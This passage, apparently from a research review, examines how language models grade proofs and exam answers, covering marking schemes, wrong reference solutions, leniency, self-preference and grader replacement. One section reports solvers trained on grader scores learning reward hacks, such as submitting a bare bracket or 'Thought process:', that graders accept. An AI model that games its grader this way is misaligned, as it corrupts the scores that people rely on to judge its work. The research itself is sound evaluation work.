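| Derived scheme, more points for hard ideas | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Derived scheme, points for milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
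| Derived scheme, both variations | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

The blind grader did worse on both sets than giving every solution the average mark, which would produce errors of 1.87 on MathArena and 1.68 on the shortlist problems. As in ProofBench, a reference solution alone helped much less than a scheme. The improvement here can't come only from sharing the human markers' rules, because the grader wrote its own scheme. Extra computation doesn't explain it either, because averaging repeated runs of the one-call grader didn't consistently help. The differences among the four scheme versions are less certain, especially on the shortlist problems, which had only 90 solutions.

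Most of the gain was in partial credit. The blind grader almost never gave a score below 3, so it couldn't separate worthless attempts from those with some progress. The versions with a derived scheme usually could. Mahdavi and colleagues found that every method, even blind grading, was fairly good at telling complete solutions from incomplete ones. A marking scheme may therefore matter less for a benchmark that only counts complete proofs than for an exam that gives marks for unfinished work.

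### What happens if the reference solution is wrong?

Yeadon and colleagues deliberately gave their five graders false solutions to the 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrupted each official answer in one of five ways: changing it by a factor of ten, flipping a sign, replacing zero with another value, switching a multiple-choice option or doubling the main number. Each false answer kept the original formatting but had to be visibly different from the correct one.

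Errors in the table are again fractions of the available marks. The last column, calculated from the published errors, shows what share of the reference solutions would have to be wrong for blind grading to be more accurate than grading with them.

| Grader | Correct solution: error | False solution: error | Correct solution: rank | False solution: rank | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
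| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.885 | 0.719 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.873 | 0.744 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.863 | 0.640 | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.828 | 0.619 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.817 | 0.589 | 28% |
| Average of the five marks | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.885 | 0.772 | 19% |

The false solutions made every grader far less accurate than it was with no solution. On five multi-mark questions, all five models gave 0 to an answer that deserved full marks.

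The rank correlations fell much less, because the models followed the false solutions only some of the time. If they had always followed them, correct answers would have scored as badly as wrong ones and the correlations would have fallen much further. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the models' average errors with false solutions ranged from about 0.29 to 0.60, so correct answers still received between 40% and 71% of the marks on average. Most wrong answers matched neither the true solution nor the false one and presumably still scored badly. Preserving much of the rank order does little for a student whose correct answer gets 0.

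The instructions probably encouraged this deference by telling the models to compare the answer with the supplied solution and to be strict, although they also allowed credit for clearly correct alternative methods. The lack of written reasoning may also have contributed. When DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned step by step before marking, its error with false solutions fell from 0.369 to 0.253. But DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons internally before answering, had an error of 0.391, so more reasoning doesn't reliably protect against a bad reference.

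These corruptions were cruder than many real mistakes, and no real answer key is wrong on every question. Still, published physics benchmarks contain wrong reference answers, and the break-even share for Grok 4.1 is only 4%. Checking the reference solutions once takes little work compared with marking a whole class against a wrong one.

### When does a marking scheme help little, or even hurt?

*QEDBENCH* appears to show that the marking scheme hardly matters. GPT-5.2 Pro graded university-level proofs under two schemes for each problem. The expert scheme let solvers skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course scheme required textbook definitions and penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. Agreement with human experts was almost the same under both, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.67 and average errors of 13% and 14% of full marks. The paper concludes that the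 model's own standard of correctness largely overrides detailed instructions.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The human experts had marked every proof under the expert scheme, so a grader that followed the course scheme perfectly should have agreed with them less. Many proofs would also get the same result under both schemes, since a proof with a broken argument fails under either. Most importantly, the comparison didn't include grading without a scheme. It suggests that replacing one detailed scheme with another changes little for GPT-5.2 Pro, but it doesn't show that the model would grade just as well with none.

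The handwritten thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich is better evidence that a detailed marking scheme can make grading worse. Kortemeyer and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same kind of scheme that the teaching assistants had used, with points for each step of the solution. When the model graded a whole problem at once, it often made bookkeeping errors or failed to complete the grading. One problem had five parts worth 15 points in total, some awarded as half points. Grading each part separately was more reliable but tended to miss nuances.

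A follow-up, *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024), kept the detailed scheme but had GPT-4-Turbo grade only one part per call. The model was instructed to go through every row of the scheme. This approach assumes that the problem was the size of the task rather than the detail of the scheme.

Most of the models that Donaldson's team tested in March 2025 agreed better with human markers when they weren't given a marking scheme, so GPT-4 may not have been the only older model that struggled with schemes. By August 2026, GPT-5.5 could apply long schemes to scripts of more than 30 pages. Pathak and colleagues say the detail of their schemes was central to its strong agreement with the official marks. This is plausible, but they didn't test the model without the schemes or with shorter ones.

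The benefit of a reference solution also depends on the type of question. On short physics questions, a correct solution alone reduced the error of the five-model average by about a third, whereas a matching reference alone reduced RefGrader's error on MathArena by only 2%. When a question carries one or two marks, the correct answer largely determines the score. A reference proof shows what earns 7 out of 7, but the grader still has to decide whether half of that proof is worth 2 marks or 4.

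## What mistakes do model graders make?

Naik and colleagues studied flawed olympiad proofs that models had accepted and found two common mistakes in all the models. Sometimes the grader repeated the flaw in its own check, and sometimes it repaired the proof without mentioning the repair. Anyone trying to improve a grader needs to know which of these mistakes led it to accept a flawed proof.

### Repeating a flaw or repairing it

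One of the proofs combined inequalities invalidly. GPT-OSS-120B reproduced the step and marked it as valid. Google's ProofAutoGrader made a similar mistake on the inequality problem described earlier. Each line of such an argument looks like ordinary algebra, so rereading it doesn't help much, but substituting a few numbers can quickly expose the error.

Another proof had an incomplete case analysis. GPT-OSS-120B invented a justification for the missing part and accepted the proof. Human markers also fill small gaps, because no proof spells out every step, but here the model supplied a core part of the argument.

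Naik and colleagues used an AI agent to search for prompts that prevent these mistakes. One prompt tells the grader to identify the premises behind each claim and check that the conclusion follows, and it caught the bad inequality. Another asks what changes would make the proof correct, and fails the proof if it needs any. Models tend to repair proofs, which can hide a gap, but this prompt makes them state the repair. Prompts like these also reject correct proofs more often, so they don't work well for grading on their own.

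### Circular proofs and missing assumptions

Model graders can miss circular arguments. *QEDBENCH* compares the comments of human experts and seven model graders on university-level proofs. One problem concerned the numbers a + b√5, with a and b rational, and the maps φ from these numbers onto themselves that preserve addition and multiplication. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had to show that φ(q) = q for every rational number q, but its argument assumed this. The human expert gave the solution 0.5 out of 1, while all seven model graders gave it full marks.

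The claim is true and has a short proof. Since φ(1) = 1, repeated addition gives φ(n) = n for every whole number n. Then n × φ(m/n) = φ(m) = m, so φ(m/n) = m/n. A model grader may accept the sentence because the claim is true, without checking the argument for it. Many specialists would let a solver state the fact without proof, so the human mark seems severe, but the graders should still have detected that the proof was circular.

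Missing assumptions are also easy to overlook, because every sentence in the solution can still be true. Another solution had to construct the dual of a graph drawn in the plane, which has one vertex for each face of the original. The dual should have as many faces as the original has vertices, but this holds only if the original is connected. If the original has two separate pieces, the dual has one face too few. The solution never used connectedness, and the human expert gave it 0.5. GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.75, deducting marks only because the text ended early.

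In a third case, a solver assumed that a graph was finite, although the theorem also holds for infinite graphs. The human expert took marks off, while almost all the model graders gave full marks. Full marks are easier to defend here, because the problem came from the benchmark's algorithms section, and in algorithms courses "graph" usually means a finite graph.

### Noticing the wrong fault

A grader can give a reasonable-looking mark to a flawed proof without finding the flaw. One solution in *QEDBENCH* claimed that the number of connected sets of vertices in a graph where every vertex has d neighbours is at most d(d − 1)^(L−1). The human expert identified this false claim as the main step of the proof. If L is the number of vertices in each set, the formula already fails for d = 3 and L = 4. In a graph with no short cycles, each vertex belongs to 28 such sets, but the formula gives a maximum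 of 24.

The solution also stopped in the middle of the argument. Gemini 3 Pro gave it 0.75 and GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.5, and both deducted marks because it was unfinished. A student who received this feedback would try to complete a proof that can't work.

Model graders may take off too few marks even when a proof is obviously incomplete. One solution restated the theorem and broke off after "We prove both directions separatel". The human score was 0, but five model graders gave it between 0.5 and 0.75. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its explanation that the text contained no proof, yet still argued for a score of 0.75.

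These explanations are weak evidence about why the graders chose their scores. Each grader first had to return only a number, then wrote its reasons in a second call that included this score. Some of the graders might have found the errors if they had worked through the proof in writing before scoring it. The comparison of comments also covers only solutions that scored below full marks, so it is better at finding scores that were too high than scores that were too low.

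### Rejecting valid steps

A strict model grader might take marks off for a missing step that any reader in the field could supply. Experts routinely skip such steps. For example, to integrate 1/(1 + x²) over the real line, a student of complex analysis can add a semicircle of radius R and write that its contribution vanishes as R grows. The full justification is that the contribution is at most πR/(R² − 1), but a specialist wouldn't ask for this line.

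*QEDBENCH* gives this as the likely reason why several graders were harsher than experts in complex analysis, where Grok 4's scores averaged 0.15 lower than the experts' and DeepSeek-V3's averaged 0.14 lower. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on average scores, and none of the comments quoted in the paper is an example of it. The discrete mathematics proofs mentioned earlier are better evidence, because o3-mini took marks off for omitting steps that the course allowed students to skip.

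Strict instructions can cause the same problem. Naik and colleagues found that a prompt requiring step-by-step checking made models reject many correct proofs. They suggest that a grader checking one step at a time may miss how the parts of a proof fit together. For example, if a solver states a claim in one paragraph and proves it two paragraphs later, a grader that judges each sentence before reading the next will report a gap that doesn't exist.

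### Why is partial credit harder than pass or fail?

A grader needs to find only one important error to fail a proof, but it has to find all of them to give the proof 3 marks out of 7. It also has to judge how serious each error is and work out which later steps still hold.

A marking scheme in *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. It gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for proving that a sequence is bounded and 2 for proving that it is periodic. Suppose a candidate's proof of boundedness has a gap. If one extra line would close the gap, the solution might deserve 6. If no argument can close it, the candidate loses all 4 points for boundedness, and also the 2 for periodicity if that proof relies on the bound, which would leave a mark of 1.

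One of the olympiad problems used by Ospanov and colleagues has the same kind of dependence. The problem concerns the digits of n^k in base 2n, and a solution that sets up that base incorrectly also loses points for later steps.

In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a grader can check whether each line follows without being able to solve the problem, but often can't judge how serious a gap is. This would explain why ProofAutoGrader gave 0 to the geometry solution that a human gave 6. It identified a real omission but didn't account for how easily the solver could have fixed it. Dang and colleagues also point out that a score can fall when a solution improves, because a promising new idea may reveal difficulties that the grader hadn't considered. A marking scheme helps by listing the ideas that matter, but it can't cover every possible gap.

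One of their tests offers some support for this argument. Their grader, Momus, is a deliberately strict prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It chose the correct one of four quality categories 28.1% of the time when grading blind on IMO-GradingBench, and 49.8% of the time when it was also given three attempts at the same problem by their solving system. The attempts may have helped it identify where the difficulty lay, but they also made it more lenient, which could account for part of the gain because it had been too strict.

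### Selecting solutions that fool the grader

A grader's mistakes do more damage when somebody uses the grader to choose among many solutions. Suppose a solver gets a hard problem right in 5% of its attempts, and a grader correctly judges 90% of both correct and wrong solutions. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader passes 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. About 68% of the accepted solutions are therefore wrong, and they contain only errors that the grader missed or excused.

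Checking each solution several times removes the grader's random mistakes but not its consistent ones. Suppose the solver can't solve a problem, but 2% of its attempts contain only errors that the grader always overlooks. If the system keeps trying until a solution passes, there is an 87% chance that 100 attempts will include at least one of these wrong solutions, which the grader will accept however many times it checks.

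Revision can make this worse. A solver that rewrites its proof in response to the grader's objections removes the faults the grader can detect and may leave the others in place. Dang and colleagues call the result a "cognitive well", a wrong solution that both the solver and the grader judge to be basically correct.

Model graders can accept flawed proofs. The clearest example is Huang and Yang's system, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks and repairs its own proofs. Luong and colleagues ran it on the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, with up to 100 parallel runs per problem. For 28 of the problems, it produced a solution that passed its own check five times, but human experts gave its solutions only 24% of the available marks.

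An outside grader may miss errors too. Dang and colleagues ran the same system again and had ProofAutoGrader mark the results. The system submitted solutions to 15 problems, and ProofAutoGrader gave full marks to 14 and zero to the other. That is 47% of the marks available across all the problems, nearly twice what experts gave in the earlier run. The second run may simply have gone better, but ProofAutoGrader also uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it could easily miss some of the same errors as the system's own check. On Google's gold-medal system, ProofAutoGrader's score differed from the experts' by about 15 percentage points.

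The wording of the one solution that ProofAutoGrader rejected had led the system's own checker to accept it. The problem asked for all functions with a certain property. The solver wrote that it had no complete solution but had proved two partial results. Dang and colleagues ran the checker on this text 20 more times, and it accepted the solution six times. After they deleted the statement that the solution was incomplete, the checker rejected it all 20 times. They suggest that this statement led the model to check only whether the partial results were true, not whether the solver had answered the question.

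If the grader accepts a wrong solution 30% of the time, that solution would pass five checks in a row only about once in 400 tries. But the system producing solutions can make so many attempts that even unlikely acceptances matter. Testing the grader on a fixed set of solutions would barely reveal this weakness.

The grader that agrees best with human marks isn't necessarily the best one to use inside a solving system, because a false pass ends the search with a wrong answer, whereas a false fail usually just leads to another round. The strict version of Momus passed 17.2% of the IMO-GradingBench solutions that humans had failed, and failed 26.1% of those that humans had passed. ProofAutoGrader, which was given reference solutions, matched human marks much more closely, but it passed 31.7% of the bad solutions while failing only 6.2% of the good ones. Dang and colleagues found that the strict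 version of Momus also worked better in their system than the more accurate version that saw three earlier attempts.

As another safeguard, the system turns a gap in a proof into a separate statement, then tries to prove both the statement and its negation in fresh calls that don't include the original proof. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on the advanced problems. Without this step, it scored 34.3%, even with a large computing budget. Human experts also marked one full run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro, and their scores were close to ProofAutoGrader's.

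The reason the fresh calls help is less certain. Dang and colleagues believe that a flawed proof "contaminates" the model's judgement of the statements inside it. Of the 73 extracted statements they tested, the system settled 30 in isolation and 25 when it also saw earlier attempts at the full problem. The researchers emphasise that 20 of those 30 failed when the model saw the extra text, but the totals imply that 15 of the other 43 succeeded only with it. A split of 20 to 15 could easily be chance, so this test is weak evidence for contamination.

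### Training a solver on a grader's scores

Training creates the same kind of selection, because a solver learns to repeat whatever the grader rewards.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with mathematics problems and graders that compared final answers with a reference. Some graders accepted meaningless answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". In all 12 of the main training runs in which the solver came to exploit such a trick, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest value of

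(how often the solver produces the trick) × (how often the grader accepts it).

The grader's weakest point was therefore not always the first to be exploited. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick that fools the grader may be the only attempt that earns a reward.

Solvers can exploit a grader even if it is accurate on ordinary answers. One grader was more accurate than the model it was built from (0.979 against 0.933), but on hard problems solvers exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original model in only one of three. The researchers had taught these solvers tricks for fooling the grader before training, and solvers that hadn't been taught them didn't exploit it within 300 steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which weakness a solver will find first than of how often solvers exploit graders in practice. For long proofs, a grader's most dangerous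 weakness is probably that it often accepts a kind of gap that solvers often leave.

A solver can also improve while its grader becomes too generous. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task outside mathematics that a program could score exactly. A solver trained on a language model's scores eventually received a perfect 1.000 from that model, while its true score on new examples rose from 0.731 to 0.865. Training on the exact scores gave almost the same result, an average of 0.871.

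Using a better grader reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers medical and science questions, a solver trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores peaked at step 200, while one trained on GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept improving until training ended. Even with the stronger grader, some of the apparent gains came from work that a panel of reference graders rejected.

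The most relevant evidence for long proofs is more encouraging. Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano, a small model that writes olympiad proofs, using GPT-OSS-20B and detailed marking schemes to score its attempts. An experienced evaluator from the team then judged a sample of its proofs and compared the results with Gemini 3 Pro's marks. The two agreed on most problems, although Gemini's marks were sometimes slightly more generous. They disagreed substantially only on a computation-heavy solution to an IMO 2025 problem, in which the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps. Other models often tried similar approaches, so the researchers don't think QED-Nano had learned to fool the grader.

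This check has a limitation, because Gemini 3 Pro wasn't the grader used in training. A solver could have learned to exploit GPT-OSS-20B's weaknesses without fooling Gemini. A separate test of final answers gives better evidence that the solver improved. The solver's score on it rose from 57.5% to 67.5% after reinforcement learning, though it hadn't trained on questions of that type and persuasive but faulty proofs wouldn't have helped.

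## How much does the result depend on which model does the grading?

Changing the grader can move a benchmark score by 18 percentage points on the same solutions. The best evidence comes from *QEDBENCH*, which has 272 proof problems from ten fields of university mathematics. Five AI systems produced more than 1,300 proofs. Experts with PhD-level training spent over 1,000 hours marking them, and seven model graders marked the same proofs using a marking scheme for each problem. A proof could score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and needed at least 0.9 to pass.

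The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. All seven model graders passed more, from 72.2% to 90.2%. The table shows the three graders with published leniency rates. The harshness rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the other figures.

| Grader | Pass rate | Leniency rate | Harshness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
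| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 8.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2.5% |

Llama 4 Maverick accepted three-quarters of the proofs that the experts had failed. It agreed with the experts on about 74% of all the proofs, but passing every proof would have given 67.7% agreement.

*QEDBENCH* names DeepSeek-V3 as the grader closest to the experts because its overall pass rate is nearest to theirs. But GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer errors, wrongly passing 12.3% of all the proofs and wrongly failing 5.9%, compared with 12.8% and 8.3% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closer to the experts' because its wrong fails offset more of its wrong passes.

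All seven graders date from 2025 or earlier and had to give a score before writing any explanation, so newer graders that reason first may do better. The most lenient graders still accepted many proofs that the experts had rejected when asked only for a pass or fail, so the scoring scale doesn't seem to be the problem.

### From error rates to benchmark scores

The earlier formula for reported pass rates also works with these error rates. For a solver with a true pass rate of p and a grader with harshness rate h and leniency rate l, the reported rate is

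p(1 − h) + (1 − p)l.

For DeepSeek-V3, this gives 0.677 × 0.877 + 0.323 × 0.396 = 0.722, which matches the published 72.2%. The published figures all come from the same marks, so the match shows only that they are consistent with each other.

If the grader has the same error rates for two solvers, the reported gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − h − l, which is Youden's J.

According to the experts, Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 86.4% of the problems and GPT-5 Pro passed 76.8%, a gap of 9.6 points. The next table gives the formula's prediction for each grader. The last column is the number of problems needed for the gap to be about twice its standard error, if the two solvers' results were independent.

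| Graded by | Gemini 3.0 Pro | GPT-5 Pro | Gap in points | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 86.4% | 76.8% | 9.6 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 84.1% | 79.0% | 5.1 | 440 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.2% | 76.5% | 4.6 | 600 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.5% | 92.3% | 2.2 | 1,000 |

With 272 problems, the experts' marks separate these two solvers clearly, but marks from any of the three models might not.

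*QEDBENCH* also gives both error rates for all seven graders when they used a stricter scheme written for undergraduate courses, with the experts' marks unchanged. At those rates, the measured gap would be 4.7 to 5.2 points with five of the graders, 3.3 with Qwen 2.5 Max and 2.4 with Llama 4 Maverick. So for comparing solvers, avoiding a poor grader matters much more than choosing among the good ones.

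Graders given reference solutions preserve more of the gap, at least on olympiad proofs. Grayzel ran three open models on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench and published their precision and recall, which can be converted into error rates.

| Grader | Pass rate | Leniency rate | Harshness rate | Share of a gap preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 34% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34% | 10% | 19% | 72% |
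| GPT-OSS-120B | 42% | 18% | 11% | 71% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51% | 28% | 5% | 68% |

The three pass rates differ by up to 17 points, but with each grader the measured gap between two solvers would be about 70% of the true gap. It is therefore fairly safe to compare solvers marked by the same grader. A single pass rate is of little use for judging a solver unless the grader's error rates are known.

A small sample can't reliably show which grader is best. GPT-OSS-120B led on Grayzel's 200-proof sample, but on the full benchmark DeepSeek-V4-Flash had higher pass/fail agreement (0.873 versus 0.842).

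### Why does the bias change between subjects?

In *QEDBENCH*, Llama 4 Maverick's average score for combinatorics proofs was 0.36 too high, and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 too high. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were too harsh in complex analysis. Llama 4 Maverick's bias was smaller over all the proofs, at about 0.11, with an average score of 0.901 against the experts' 0.795.

The researchers conclude that graders behave differently in different fields. Part of the pattern would appear even if they didn't. Subtracting p from the formula for the reported pass rate gives the bias:

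(1 − p)l − ph.

A grader passes too many proofs overall when few deserve to pass, and too few when most do. If l is the rate at which it passes wrong proofs and h the rate at which it fails correct ones, the two kinds of error cancel when the share of proofs that deserve to pass is l/(l + h), which is 76% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 would therefore look generous in a hard field and harsh in an easy one, even if its error rates were the same in both. Combinatorics was hard for the solvers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solving only 27.3% of the problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 only 9.1%, whereas the researchers describe complex analysis as close to saturated.

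Constant error rates can't easily explain the whole effect. Even if every complex analysis proof had deserved to pass, a harshness rate of 12.3% would have lowered DeepSeek-V3's pass rate by only 12.3 points. Its average score would probably have fallen by less than 0.123, because a good proof that narrowly fails still gets 0.75. The observed drop was 0.14, so DeepSeek-V3 may have been harsher in this field than in others.

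It could also be chance, since some fields contain very few problems. The published pass rates for combinatorics are all multiples of 1/11, which suggests 11 problems and 55 proofs. The direction of these biases is more believable than their exact size.

### What if a grader treats solvers differently?

The formula for the gap assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every solver. If they aren't, the grader can shrink the gap further, exaggerate it or reverse it. The experts failed 23.2% of GPT-5 Pro's proofs. If Llama 4 Maverick accepted 84% of those flawed proofs instead of 75%, and graded Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs as before, the expected gap of 2.2 points would disappear. DeepSeek-V3 would have to accept 60% of GPT-5 Pro's flawed proofs instead of 40% to have the same effect.

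Such differences are plausible, because solvers make different mistakes and write in different styles. In *QEDBENCH*, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical notation (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores tracked the experts' most closely, did not, so the denser proofs probably weren't better. The effect is weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation in scores, but it would consistently help a solver that uses dense notation.

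Better graders can also give too much credit to proofs that only look good. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* examined 50 solutions on which ProofGrader had made large errors. It typically scored these proofs too high because they followed the marking scheme's structure or used sophisticated-looking methods, even though their central claims were false.

### Do graders favour their own model family?

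The most worrying bias is self-preference, in which a grader scores its own solutions, or those of related models from the same company, higher than they deserve. On the 2025 USAMO, OpenAI's o4-mini gave noticeably more points to solutions by OpenAI models. But a higher score for a related model does not prove bias, because that model's solutions may be better.

*QEDBENCH* measures whether graders favour proofs from their own model family, using a regression that accounts for the experts' score, each grader's general strictness and how highly the graders scored that particular proof. On the 0–1 scale, Gemini gave its own family's proofs 0.033 more than expected, while Claude gave its own 0.002 less, GPT 0.009 less and DeepSeek 0.014 less.

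*QEDBENCH* says in its conference abstract that this analysis rules out self-preference as a simple explanation for its results. That is right for the general leniency it found, since Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient grader, didn't mark any proofs by Llama models. But the Gemini effect isn't negligible in a ranking. The experts gave Gemini 3.0 Pro an average score of 0.91 and GPT-5 Pro 0.84, so an extra 0.033 is nearly half of the gap between the top two solvers.

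Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, also found little sign that models favor their own answers. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams, six of them in mathematics or physics, and then each graded both sets of answers. Luna gave its own answers 87.4% of the marks and Sonnet's 88.6%. Sonnet gave its own answers 86.4% and Luna's 86.1%.

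The graders in both studies had marking schemes or official answers for most of the questions, which may have left less room for favouritism. However, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites another study which found that graders favoured models from their own family even when they had marking schemes. It also cites research linking self-preference to how predictable a text is to the grader. A model's own phrasing is predictable to it, so it could favour its own work without identifying it as its own.

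Experiments on medical answers support this explanation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each grader's ranking of its own answer with other graders' rankings of the same answer. Every grader ranked its own answer higher than the others did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Most proof graders never see the solver's name, but these results suggest that this does very little to reduce the bias.

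Models differ in how much they favor their own family when grading. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders of the time gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral graders didn't. Testing one grader therefore can't show that another is fair.

### Favouritism or shared mistakes?

A model can grade solutions from its own model family too generously even if it has no preference for them. Suppose it misreads a condition in a problem and reaches a wrong answer. If it then grades that answer, it may misread the condition again and miss the error.

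Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They had models from several families answer questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, then judge whether their own and other models' answers were correct. Models that were better at solving the questions accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

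A good solver's few wrong answers are likely to be on questions it consistently misunderstands, which would explain why it fails to catch them. Lu and colleagues also found that graders accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled those the grader would write, even when the two models came from different families.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers, including mathematics problems, to distinguish cases where a model was right to prefer its own answer from cases where it was wrong to. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but largely because those answers were better. They were most likely to prefer their own wrong answers on questions they were bad at solving.

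A model that can't solve a problem may accept any wrong answer to it, including its own, and this could look like self-preference. A fair test has to compare how often the grader accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran four earlier experiments with an added baseline for the grader's general quality. One of those experiments included the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems.

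Favouritism and shared mistakes affect a benchmark in the same way, because both raise the leniency rate for related solvers. A grader from an unrelated model family reduces both problems. But when a leaderboard includes solvers from all the major companies, most strong graders will be related to at least one solver.

### Are good solvers good graders?

Over a wide range of ability, models that are better at solving problems are usually better at grading solutions. Lu and colleagues found that models with higher solving accuracy also tended to judge answers more accurately. *S2J* (2025) found the same pattern among models used to score answers in training and calls solving ability a bottleneck for judging. But solving ability isn't enough, because *S2J* also found that models often misjudged answers to problems they could solve.

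Among strong models, solving ability is a poor predictor of grading accuracy. Gemini 3.0 Pro was the best solver in *QEDBENCH*, but it was a more lenient grader than GPT-5.2 Pro. The experts' scores averaged 0.795, GPT-5.2 Pro's 0.830 and Gemini's 0.855. Gemini Deep Think showed a similar mismatch between solving and grading on IMO-GradingBench.

A newer model may grade little better than an older one. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) tested three models with the RefGrader procedure on 90 proofs marked by humans. When each model read each proof once, the correlation with the human marks was 0.563 for a small Nemotron model, 0.742 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.766 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small model was clearly worse, but 90 proofs are too few to tell the two Gemini models apart.

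The link is weak partly because a grader must decide how many points to deduct for an error, as well as find it. One problem in *QEDBENCH* was to construct a function that belongs to Lᵖ but to no other space L^q. (A function is in Lᵖ if the integral of its absolute value to the power p is finite.) GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained that one solver's construction failed because the function also belonged to L^q for every q below p, but still gave the solution 0.5 for partial progress. Experts gave two failed attempts at the same problem 0 and 0.25.

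A grader's own ability to solve the problem can matter much less when it is given an official answer. Lin's six main graders were Luna and Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Differences between the answers being graded explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences in how high each grader scored on average explained only 0.2%. Most of the remaining variation came from graders disagreeing about particular answers. Two more powerful models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores.

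A grader's own ability matters more when it has no official answer. When Lin removed the marking schemes and official answers from 12 of the questions, agreement between the graders (intraclass correlation) fell to 0.63, from 0.88 with the full scheme and 0.89 with only the official answer. The graders also became more generous, by 7.4% of full marks.

These results don't show that just any model can grade proofs. Lin's figures measure agreement between models, because no human marked the answers. The 95.6% also partly reflects differences between easy and hard questions, which any competent grader would notice. A proof has no short official answer to match, and even with detailed marking schemes, the *QEDBENCH* graders' pass rates differed by 18 points.

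### Does more reasoning help?

Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. Grayzel found that this setting made no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose pass/fail agreement with humans was 0.840 at both the default and the high setting, but had a large effect for GPT-OSS-120B. The settings aren't comparable between companies, since one model's default may involve as much reasoning as another's maximum.

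In Lin's experiment, more reasoning changed a grader's average score by at most 0.6% of full marks when the scheme was available. It did make repeated scores more consistent. Luna's scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 8.0% of full marks at low effort and 3.8% at high effort.

Reasoning effort mattered more when Lin removed the official answers. Luna's scores then differed from those the graders had agreed on with the full scheme by 14.3% of full marks at low effort and 11.4% at high effort. The extra reasoning made up for only a small part of what the official answers had provided.

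Reasoning can also reduce self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that graders were less likely to favour their own wrong answers when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. But reasoning doesn't stop graders from being too lenient about errors they find. In some *QEDBENCH* runs, graders wrote a critique of the proof and often identified a serious flaw but still gave a passing or overly generous score.

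### What happens when a grader is replaced?

Companies regularly retire models, so a benchmark can still be in use after its grader is gone. Luong and colleagues, for example, built ProofAutoGrader on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once that model is unavailable, anyone testing a new solver will need a different grader, and the new scores won't be directly comparable with the old ones.

The predicted scores for *QEDBENCH* show how misleading it can be to change graders between models. If a benchmark used Llama 4 Maverick to grade GPT-5 Pro and then DeepSeek-V3 to grade Gemini 3.0 Pro, it would report about 92% for GPT-5 Pro and 81% for Gemini, even though Gemini is the better solver.

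These two graders are unusually different, but an ordinary update can also cause problems. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced three open models with their direct successors and had old and new versions score the same machine-learning research proposals. They describe a grader's score for a proposal x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b),

where z(x) contains the grader's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight given to each quality, b is the grader's general generosity, and g turns the result into a score. A change in b raises or lowers every score. A change in w can reverse the order of two proposals. If g becomes too flat, different proposals receive the same score.

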